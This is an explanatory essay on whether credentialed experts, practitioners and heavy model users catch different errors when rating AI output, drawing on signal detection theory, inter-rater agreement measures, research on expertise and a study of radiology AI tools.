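# Practitioner knowledge and credentialed expertise in catching AI model errors

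## Who the raters are and how their error-catching is measured

Developers of AI systems, and the hospitals, agencies and publishers that use them, rely on people, called raters, annotators or evaluators, to judge the systems' outputs. Raters mark an output right or wrong, score it on a scale, or choose the better of two. Companies use these judgements to compare models and often to train new ones. Some raters hold a medical degree or a professorship, some do the daily work that the output is meant to support, and some are contractors with no background in the subject. Researchers can test whether these differences lead people to catch different errors, but they need to define carefully who counts as an expert and what counts as catching an error.

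Suppose a night nurse asks a language model how to care for an elderly patient who is confined to bed after a hip operation and is receiving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The page-long answer is mostly sound, but one line wrongly recommends vitamin K to reverse the heparin if the patient bleeds. Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, a different drug, and the antidote to heparin is protamine. Another line recommends that two staff turn the patient every two hours through the night to prevent pressure sores. This is reasonable in principle, but the ward has only two nurses after midnight and ten patients who need turning. At ten minutes each, turning them would occupy both nurses for 100 of every 120 minutes. The answer ends with the remark that every patient's journey is unique.

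A pharmacist would probably notice that vitamin K is the wrong antidote for heparin. The night nurse would see at once that nobody can follow the turning schedule. Someone who reads model output all day would recognise the closing sentence as a stock phrase, and might therefore go back and check the confident claim about the antidote. These are guesses about likely readers, and many nurses would also know what reverses heparin.

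### Credentials, practice and familiarity with models

People usually use the word "expert" without separating credentials, practice in the field and experience with model output. A *credentialed expert*'s standing rests on a degree, licence, board certification or academic post. A *practitioner* regularly does the work the output is meant to support, with or without a high formal credential. A *heavy user*, in any field, works with language-model output daily and so knows its typical patterns. A *generalist rater* is a crowd worker, contractor or member of the public who rates output without training or practice in its subject.

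One person can fit several of these descriptions. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers who were evaluating AI tools in the radiology department of a large US hospital. All were board-certified radiologists. Most still read scans every day or every week, and some led AI research projects or tested vendors' tools. The tools they knew classified images and did not write text. If such a group catches more errors than crowd workers, the reason could be their certification, their regular scan reading or their experience of seeing many AI tools fail. Most real comparisons between "experts" and "non-experts" confound these factors to some degree.

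Raters described as experts can also be poorly matched to the subject they are judging. For *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, each with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. In one, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, but it is copied earlier, before the cell begins to divide. All twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it. They had credentials and teaching experience, but the experience relevant to this error was in biology.

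### Know-what, know-how and tacit knowledge

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that practice adds something to book learning. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises and recites them all but still plays badly, because he cannot see which maxim fits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of holding more facts.

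The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi approached the same subject through perception and skill. *Tacit knowledge*, in his sense, is what people use in doing a task but cannot fully put into words, as when a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) held that diagnosis is similar. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he added the case of medical students who struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

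Research on organisations has two terms for these ideas, which Lebovitz and colleagues apply to AI. *Know-what* is knowledge that people can write down as answers or labels, and *know-how* is the skill they show in doing the work. The distinction matters for rating because an answer key contains only know-what. The claim about vitamin K contradicts a fact in any reference book, but a rater who used only the book would pass the turning schedule because nothing in the book contradicts it.

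Philosophers still argue over whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revived "intellectualist" school, which holds that know-how consists of knowing facts. In many versions of this view, the person must grasp those facts in a specially practical way. The debate matters little for the study of raters, since someone can evidently recite the facts about swimming without being able to swim.

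Credentials and practice can each involve both know-what and know-how, though. A doctor's licence, for example, is evidence of some know-how, because medical students also train on wards. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) associates certification with explicit knowledge, which examiners can test, and tacit knowledge with time spent among practitioners, but Polanyi himself wrote that the two kinds of knowledge "are not sharply divided". A rating form that requires a written reason for every flag may miss some problems that practitioners notice but cannot explain.

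### Detection and false alarms

*Ground truth* means the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a rater. They use it to calculate a rater's *detection rate*, the share of real errors that the rater flags, and *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that the rater flags as wrong. Neither rate means much alone, because a rater who flags every output detects all the errors but also has a 100% false-alarm rate.

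Dong and colleagues asked twelve raters to review an AI judge's scores for videos, after secretly changing some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters caught 44% of the 26 usable alterations and objected to 10% of the scores that the AI had got roughly right. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%), and four-point alterations more often than two-point ones (55% versus 29%).

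Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, explains why a rater with a higher detection rate is not necessarily better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. It assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the rater flags the output when the evidence passes a threshold. *Discrimination* is how far apart sound and faulty outputs lie on that scale of evidence. *Response bias* is where the rater sets the threshold. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a toy example with 20 hits, 5 misses, 10 false alarms and 15 correct rejections. The detection rate is therefore 80% and the false-alarm rate 40%, which gives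 a d′ of 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. The teachers' detection rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of about 1.13.

So raters who catch 80% of errors and raters who catch 44% can be equally good at telling sound from faulty. On 100 answers of which 20 are wrong, the 80% group would raise 48 flags, 16 of them deserved. The 44% group would raise about 17, of which roughly 9 are deserved. A hospital that can afford to sift through false alarms may well prefer the 80% group. But the 44% group could probably match it by objecting more readily, and nothing in these figures suggests that either group knows more than the other. (The formula does assume bell curves of equal width, which real data may not have.)

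Research on misinformation ran into this problem. An online game called *Bad News* teaches players the tricks behind false stories, and early tests found that players then believed false posts less. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. Players had become more inclined to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported four replications with a total of 353 students. Belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and by 0.51 for true ones, and discrimination did not change. A later paper, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), pooled 33 experiments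 with 37,025 people and found that games and videos do improve discrimination. One of the team, Sander van der Linden, had helped develop *Bad News*. Researchers on both sides now use signal detection theory, and neither side would accept a rise in "false" verdicts as proof of skill.

Flag counts are also hard to interpret when a model does the checking. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared language models with human annotators as judges of machine-written specifications. The models flagged errors at 3 to 23 times the human rate. The paper calls this over-flagging, which is reasonable if the humans found nearly every error. The flag counts alone can't show whether they did, or whether some of the models' extra flags marked real errors that the humans missed.

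### Agreement between raters

Many studies lack a trusted ground truth, so they report *inter-rater agreement* instead, which is how often raters give the same judgement on the same item. Raw agreement is a poor guide when errors are rare. For example, two raters who each flag 5 of 100 answers, but never the same one, would still have 90% raw agreement.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes |
|---|---|---|
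| **Rater A flags** | 0 | 5 |
| **Rater A passes** | 5 | 90 |

The two raters give the same verdict on 90 of 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with the formula κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is observed agreement and Pe is chance agreement. If each rater flagged 5% of answers at random, both would flag an answer 0.25% of the time and both would pass it 90.25% of the time, so Pe is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, so these two raters agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

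Kappa also depends on how common flags are, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* points out. If each rater had flagged 50 answers, 45 of them the same, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Some researchers therefore report agreement separately for each verdict, as planned in the protocol *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*. For the pair in the table, agreement is 95% for passes and zero for flags.

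Kappa doesn't show whether raters who disagree are catching real errors. If the 100 answers contain exactly ten errors and each rater flagged a different five, each has a detection rate of 50% with no false alarms, and together they catch every error. Kappa would be the same, −0.05, if all ten flagged answers were correct and every flag was a false alarm.

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Its versions can give quite different results. Suppose one rater scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a colleague scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The version that measures consistency is a perfect 1, although the two raters never gave the same answer the same score. The version that measures absolute agreement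 is about 0.77 because it includes the constant one-point gap as disagreement. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, which compared three language models with an expert panel, used the absolute-agreement version for ratings on a scale and kappa for yes-or-no judgements.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with categories, ranks or numbers. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists, uses common cut-offs that treat 0.80 and above as high agreement and anything below 0.67 as poor. The twelve teachers in *EduPanel* had an alpha of 0.38, which is poor by that standard. It rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores and comments. The rise is weak evidence that their judgement improved, because people who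 read the same comments tend to converge whether or not the comments are right.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that two groups catch different errors, a study has to give both groups the same outputs. If physicians rate one model's answers and crowd workers rate another's, differences between the models will look like differences between the raters.

Measuring error-catching also requires errors that have been confirmed independently of the raters. Researchers can plant them, which gives an exact count, but their choice of errors can bias the result. Dong and colleagues left out any alteration that a rater could recognise only with subject knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair to all twelve raters, but it also removed the errors on which a biologist and a physicist would be most likely to differ. Using naturally occurring errors avoids this problem, but then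 someone must decide what counts as an error, and that person's own background may influence the decision. In *EduPanel*, a single researcher decided after reading the AI's comments.

Each group needs several raters. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors, without being told it had any. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let an attacker tamper with the database. All three noticed an ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out. This is consistent with occupation shaping what people catch, but with only one programmer, the difference could be due to the individual rather than the occupation.

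Having several raters per group also provides a baseline for comparing pairs, since two people with the same background will catch somewhat different errors too. If every rater independently catches half the errors, any two of them will together catch 75%. A nurse and a pharmacist who together catch 75% are therefore not evidence that their professions catch different errors. *Complementarity* is the degree to which one group catches errors that another misses. To show it, the mixed pair has to catch more errors than either a pair of nurses or a pair of pharmacists, at a similar false-alarm rate.

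Results must be broken down by *error class*, a group of errors of one kind, such as false facts, omissions or advice that cannot work locally, because overall rates can hide large differences. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), where the reviewers were language models, the best set-up found 50% of factual errors, and no set-up found more than 18% of errors about context. The list of classes needs input from more than one group. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a multidisciplinary research team and then ten domain experts examined AI answers to scholarly questions. All seven of the schema's categories came up again in the experts' unprompted comments, but the experts put more weight on scholarly quality and consistency.

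None of this separates credentials from practice or from familiarity with models. To separate them, a study has to recruit people who differ in one and match on the others. For instance, a hospital could compare nurses who use a language model every day with colleagues who never do but have the same qualifications and work on the same wards. Even then, the nurses who took up the tool early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how inclined they were to trust it to begin with.

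## What research on expertise says about credentials, experience and practice

Psychologists and sociologists were studying expert judgement decades before anyone hired experts to check language models. Psychologists mainly studied when experience makes people accurate, while sociologists were more interested in what people learn on the job that better-qualified outsiders don't know. Hardly any of this work is about finding errors in text, so applying it to raters takes some guesswork. It does give reasons to expect practitioners and credentialed experts to miss different errors, and it suggests that career length is a poor guide to how many errors someone will catch.

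### When practice makes judgement reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to identify where they disagreed about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his assessments barely predicted how they performed at the training school.

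They explain the difference by treating skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog. Such recognition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany what the person is trying to judge, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. There are probably some warning signs before a burning building collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether it collapses. Share prices and long-range political events offer almost no valid cues, so even decades of experience can't produce skill at predicting them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

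Under the right conditions, practice can teach people things that are not yet in the literature. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues through structured interviews about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A rater who relied on the textbooks of the time would have had no reason to object to an AI answer that left these cues out, and one who knew only adult infections might have flagged a correct answer as wrong. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues then went into a training programme.

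People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

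People can't easily tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and even thin evidence can be very consistent. People can also be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is the norm in the professions. If they are right, whether auditors are good raters depends on what they are rating, and how sure they feel won't help much in identifying what they rate well.

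Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that differences between tasks explained much of the disagreement among researchers about how well experts perform. Decision researchers had a low opinion of experts, but had mostly studied those who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who thought highly of experts, had mostly studied work on unchanging subjects, such as physics problems. In the studies Shanteau reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants were among those who did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups.

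| Feature of the task | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Things | People's behaviour |
| Stability | It stays the same while they look | It keeps changing |
| Repetition | Similar cases come up again and again | Each case is unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Method | They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement |
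| Structure | They can break the problem into parts | They have to judge it whole |

### What this predicts about checking AI output

Some features of checking an AI answer make expertise easier to develop. The text doesn't change, and a rater can split it into separate claims and look some of them up. But feedback is often missing. A rater who judges 500 answers and never hears which flags were right has almost no chance to learn from them. Rating experience should therefore add little skill unless someone tells the raters how they did.

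Raters still bring skills they learned elsewhere, under better conditions. The night nurse in the earlier example knows by the end of a shift whether two people can turn ten patients every two hours, and has probably found out many times. The same nurse may never hear what happened to patients after they went home. The theory therefore predicts that practitioners will be good at catching errors whose consequences show up quickly in their own work, but not especially good when the consequences appear months later or in another department. Credentialed experts should do best when an error contradicts something teachers and examiners once corrected them on, such as the antidote to heparin. Many people have had both kinds of feedback, so the prediction is more about kinds of error than job titles.

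Cues that help people spot errors in human writing may not work on a model's writing. Supervisors learn to look harder at a muddled report because muddled prose often goes with muddled thinking. A language model can write fluently whether or not it has the facts right, so fluency is a much less useful cue. Heavy users could learn better cues, but only if they regularly check answers against something reliable. Reading model output all day without checking it should teach them to recognise its style but not its mistakes.

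Some organisations do give feedback, but its value is doubtful. If a company scores raters by how often they agree with the majority, they get quick, clear feedback, but it teaches them to predict other raters. When most raters miss the vitamin K error, the pharmacist who flags it loses points. Feedback is better when it uses cases where someone has established the answer independently. In PERFORMS, a UK breast screening scheme, radiologists, and radiographers without medical degrees, read sets of mammograms with known diagnoses and learn which cancers they missed. A company could similarly plant errors for raters to find and reveal them afterwards.

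Expertise may also fail to prevent lapses in attention. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is one form of automation bias. They also note that algorithms beat people at highly predictable tasks because people's attention occasionally lapses. Someone checking a long run of mostly correct answers is exposed to both effects.

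Klein's "premortem", a method for reviewing plans, might help. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Treating the failure as certain is meant to help people think of more criticisms. A rater could likewise start by assuming that an answer has harmed a patient. That would probably produce more flags, but anyone who tries it should also count the false alarms.

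### Doing the work and talking about it

Psychology explains when practice improves judgement, but explains less about what practitioners know that nobody has written down. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of such knowledge among British physicists trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure and had been announced by a Canadian defence laboratory. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with people who already had a working laser. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

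In a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins later gave an example of what the papers left out. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor was large and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. The lead was too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

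Every connection in such a diagram can be correct, so a rater who checked it against a physics textbook would pass it, whereas someone who had built the laser might ask where the capacitor goes. By analogy, practitioners should have their clearest advantage over book-trained raters in catching omissions and instructions that are correct on paper but fail in use, like the turning schedule.

However, the laser builders could not reliably explain why their lasers worked. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months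 and £2,000. One scientist admitted to having four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. Some of these people would probably have wrongly flagged an AI answer that recommended banister rail. Practical experience can lead people to reject correct answers as well as catch errors, particularly when they have seen only one method succeed.

Collins is careful about how far he generalizes from this case. He chose a new, experimental field partly because the tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he calls it "untypically suitable" for his argument. Some of the failures also came from people keeping quiet about things they could easily have written down. Laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had got there first.

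Collins and Robert Evans later turned these observations into a classification of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). *Contributory expertise* is enough skill to contribute to a field's work. *Interactional expertise* is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work, as a sociologist might after long fieldwork among physicists. Neither depends on certificates. The scientists at the centre of a technical dispute usually have the same degrees as colleagues outside it, but they have also done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on subjects outside their specialism. The twelve teachers who accepted a false claim about meiosis in *EduPanel* fit this view well. Collins and Evans don't think experience is enough either. Someone may have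 spent years drawing up astrological charts without gaining any expertise that would help with a technical decision.

It isn't obvious which of the two kinds of expertise a rater needs. The go-betweens who had never built a laser couldn't teach others to build one, but judging work is often easier than doing it, and many good restaurant critics would make poor chefs. Collins and Evans think interactional expertise can be enough to understand and combine what different specialists know. The question matters more now that people routinely supervise work they couldn't do themselves. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that experienced people handle familiar situations by feel, but that assessing an AI system's work calls for slower, more reflective judgement. They think people develop that judgement largely in the entry-level jobs that AI may be removing.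 Their argument is philosophical and rests on examples such as an accountant learning to build AI-assisted reporting systems, so it doesn't show how many errors such supervisors catch. The psychologist Fernand Gobet also disputes the model of skill they rely on, arguing that it badly underestimates how much analysis experts do.

### Sheep farmers and scientists after Chernobyl

The best-known case of practitioners finding fault with official experts comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on upland pastures. In May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and restrictions in Scotland followed. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers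 in the UK* reports that the restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, roughly a fifth of the national flock.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne described how the Cumbrian farmers responded to the scientists' advice. The farmers knew how hill sheep graze and move on open fells, and how rainwater behaves there, so they could see a fault in a field experiment that kept sheep penned on a test plot. Penned sheep don't live like sheep on the open hill, so the results would not be a good guide to the farmers' flocks. The scientists ignored the farmers' advice.

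The farmers knew less than popular versions of the story sometimes suggest. The official advice also relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soil, and knowing how sheep graze would not have been enough to correct it. The farmers could not have seen the contamination by looking at their animals either, and the ministry found it by measurement. The farmers had no formal qualifications in the subject, and Collins and Evans add that they lacked the interactional expertise to put their case in terms the scientists would accept. In this reading, two groups of specialists each held part of the answer, and the scientists should have tried to learn from the farmers. If the scientists did not, the farmers needed an intermediary who understood both sides, such as a sympathetic scientist from an environmental group.

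Raters can run into a similar problem. If a form offers only the boxes "factually correct" and "factually incorrect", a nurse has nowhere to record that the ward can't follow a schedule. Someone who designs the form or reads the comments has to know enough about nursing to understand the objection.

Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with knowledge of the nuclear plant's track record, which was largely separate from their knowledge of sheep. Many had lived near the plant, at Sellafield, for decades and had dealt with its managers before, so they treated its statements with more suspicion than an outsider would. Heavy users of language models may likewise doubt a confidently worded sentence on a subject they know nothing about, because they have seen similar sentences turn out false.

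But this kind of suspicion is hard to evaluate. Nobody gave the farmers a mix of sound and faulty official statements and counted how many of each they rejected, so we know they made a striking catch but not how often they would have raised false alarms. The case is also famous because the scientists were wrong, so it can't show how often local practitioners are right when they and scientists disagree.

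Scholars also disagree about what Wynne's sheep-farming case means. Wynne mainly argued that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their social relationships and identities. Wynne (2008) lists Collins and Evans among the critics who share important misconceptions of his work, and asks whether the dispute is about expert knowledge at all or about the public's own concerns and meanings. A sceptical reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Woolly thinking in the field*) recounts the failed experiment but doubts that a theory of social identity adds much to it. The farmers' objection to the penned sheep holds whichever reading is right, and it is the part of the case most relevant to raters.

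### Years of experience and accuracy

Large reviews that measure experience in years find a much smaller benefit from practice than the stories about laser builders and farmers suggest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies from 1970 to 1996 in which 4,607 counselling psychologists and other clinicians made judgements that could be scored for accuracy. Those with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A follow-up on studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, found a similar difference of 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26.

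The effect is small but probably not zero, slightly better than many earlier researchers had concluded. The estimate combines years of practice with years of education, so it gives little support for recruiting raters by credentials instead. The small effect also fits the theory. Shanteau listed clinical psychologists among the experts who perform poorly, and they judge human behaviour, often without learning how a case turned out.

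Experts make errors partly because their judgments are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He used each clinician's answers to build a simple formula that imitated that clinician, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge, but they applied the same rule every time, and the clinicians did not. A rater may likewise know what counts as an error but flag it on one occasion and let it through on another.

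The pattern is worse for doctors. *Systematic review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) looked at how doctors' performance changed with age or years since graduation. It covered 59 articles, according to a summary from NEJM, which measured medical knowledge, adherence to standards for diagnosis, prevention and treatment, and patients' health. Only one study found that performance rose with years in practice on every outcome it measured. Overall, performance tended to fall with years in practice, and this held when the reviewers kept only the studies with the most objective measures. They concluded that doctors who have been in practice longer may be at risk of giving lower-quality care. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured performance in too many different ways.

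This doesn't mean that seeing patients makes doctors worse, because older doctors trained under older standards and most of the measures compare them with current ones. A doctor who graduated thirty years ago may have excellent bedside judgement but outdated knowledge of drug guidelines, and three of the four kinds of measure would mostly pick up the outdated knowledge. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues conclude in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that accumulated experience has good effects, such as quick and accurate pattern recognition, as well as bad ones. The risk in recruiting senior doctors as raters is that they could mark a correct AI answer as wrong because it follows a guideline that changed last year.

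Both reviews also compare people within a profession, and show that a clinician with twenty years' experience is often not much better than one with five, and sometimes worse. They do not compare either with somebody who has never done the job, and the difference between no practice and some could be far larger. Years in the job are also a crude measure of practice, because a radiographer who reads thousands of mammograms a year and learns the results gets more useful practice than a colleague who has been in the department longer but reads few.

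### Comparing kinds of expertise directly

A better test gives people with different backgrounds the same material and counts what they find. Jakob Nielsen ran such a test in 1992 on heuristic evaluation, in which people inspect a computer interface and list its usability problems. Novices, usability specialists, and usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface all examined the same telephone banking system. The specialists found more problems than the novices, and the specialists who knew that kind of interface found the most. This result is among the more relevant in the older literature because inspecting an interface for faults resembles rating AI output more than diagnosing a patient does.

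Nielsen's study suggests that general skill at finding faults and knowledge of a particular field each add something. But it did not test people who knew telephone systems well and lacked usability training. They would have been most like practitioners such as the night nurse, who know the work but have never learned to evaluate anything formally. Without such a group, the study can't show how many problems practitioners would find on their own, or whether they would find any that the usability specialists missed.

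## Diagnostic tools that passed expert-labelled tests and failed in the clinic

Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 radiology managers who were evaluating AI tools that had already passed their developers' tests. Other radiologists had supplied the answers for several of those tests, but the managers still found faults the tests had missed.

The researchers spent 11 months in the department in 2019, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The department was considering five image-reading tools. All five had high reported accuracy but disappointed the managers in trials at the hospital.

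Developers mostly reported accuracy as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because an AUC measures agreement with the labels, errors in the labels make it less trustworthy.

| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
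|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Cancer on a mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Two senior chest radiologists |
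| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 (a measure of overlap) | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |

### Bone age and mammography

Radiologists judge whether a child is growing normally by comparing an X-ray of the hand with the pictures in a reference atlas and picking the closest match. The bone age tool does this automatically and enters the result in a report. Its labels came from three specialists with nine, eight and two years of experience after their fellowships. One manager said that labels from people who had read thousands of bone ages would be more trustworthy than those from newly trained college students. But the developers had tested the tool only at their own hospital.

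For the trial, two senior radiologists each estimated the bone age of every hand, and the managers used the average as the right answer. The tool's estimates often differed from this average. The managers wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard, since hospitals use several atlases and methods, and even colleagues in one department can differ. They then realised they didn't know how often their own radiologists agreed with each other, or with themselves on a second reading. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," one said. No later test reveals a child's true bone age, so the managers could tell from the trial that the tool's estimates differed from the radiologists', but not which were wrong.

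The mammography tool marks suspicious regions on a single mammogram and gives the whole image a malignancy score. Its developers tested it against biopsy results, which are better labels because they depend much less on anyone's reading of the image. They reported an AUC 0.11 higher than the radiologists'.

The managers objected that the radiologists in that comparison had read each mammogram without the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the tool would have the same information. One manager described the set-up as "not even close to real practice". At work, a radiologist looks at earlier images to see what has changed, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that the profession considers it malpractice not to.

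The paper's text describes these readers as producing the ground truth, but a table lists biopsy results instead. Most likely, the biopsies supplied the correct answers and the readers supplied the human score that the tool beat. If so, the labels were sound, but the test understated how well the radiologists perform at work. The tool's lead might shrink or vanish against radiologists who could see the earlier images.

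The hospital's trial used a weaker standard than the developers had. It judged the tool in most cases against one radiologist's opinion, with pathology results or a three-month follow-up where available. One manager said both the tool and the radiologist had often been wrong. Another pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative result was a missed cancer. So the trial is weak evidence that the tool was less accurate than advertised, although the managers had good reason not to rely on the tool.

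### The same radiologists, doing a different task

Specialists in paediatric radiology made the bone age labels, and the managers who questioned those labels were board-certified radiologists, so this is not simply a case of practitioners knowing better than credentialed experts. For the trials, the managers chose labellers from among their own colleagues, and came to doubt their labels too. When the managers projected one of the hospital's own brain tumour outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in it and described quite different ways they would have drawn it.

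The difference lay in how the radiologists used their knowledge. A labeller looks at an image and records an answer, which captures know-what. At work, the same radiologist can also read the patient's history, compare earlier scans, talk to colleagues, and recommend an ultrasound or a biopsy if the image is unclear. Lebovitz and colleagues call this know-how, and argue that the labels left it out. If they are right, a company that hires an experienced radiologist to rate AI output but provides only one cropped image and a box for the answer will miss most of what that experience could add.

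In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advised readers to look past performance reports and find out what ground truth a tool is based on. The hospital's managers had asked about this before the trials, but mainly about how many people made the labels and how qualified and experienced they were, and the answers satisfied them. They would have learned more by asking what the labellers could see and do.

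Lebovitz and colleagues quote the managers at length but give no accuracy figures from the trials, so it is hard to tell how far the tools fell short. The managers came up with their explanations after the disappointing results, and nobody checked whether labels made with earlier images and full records would have produced a better tool.

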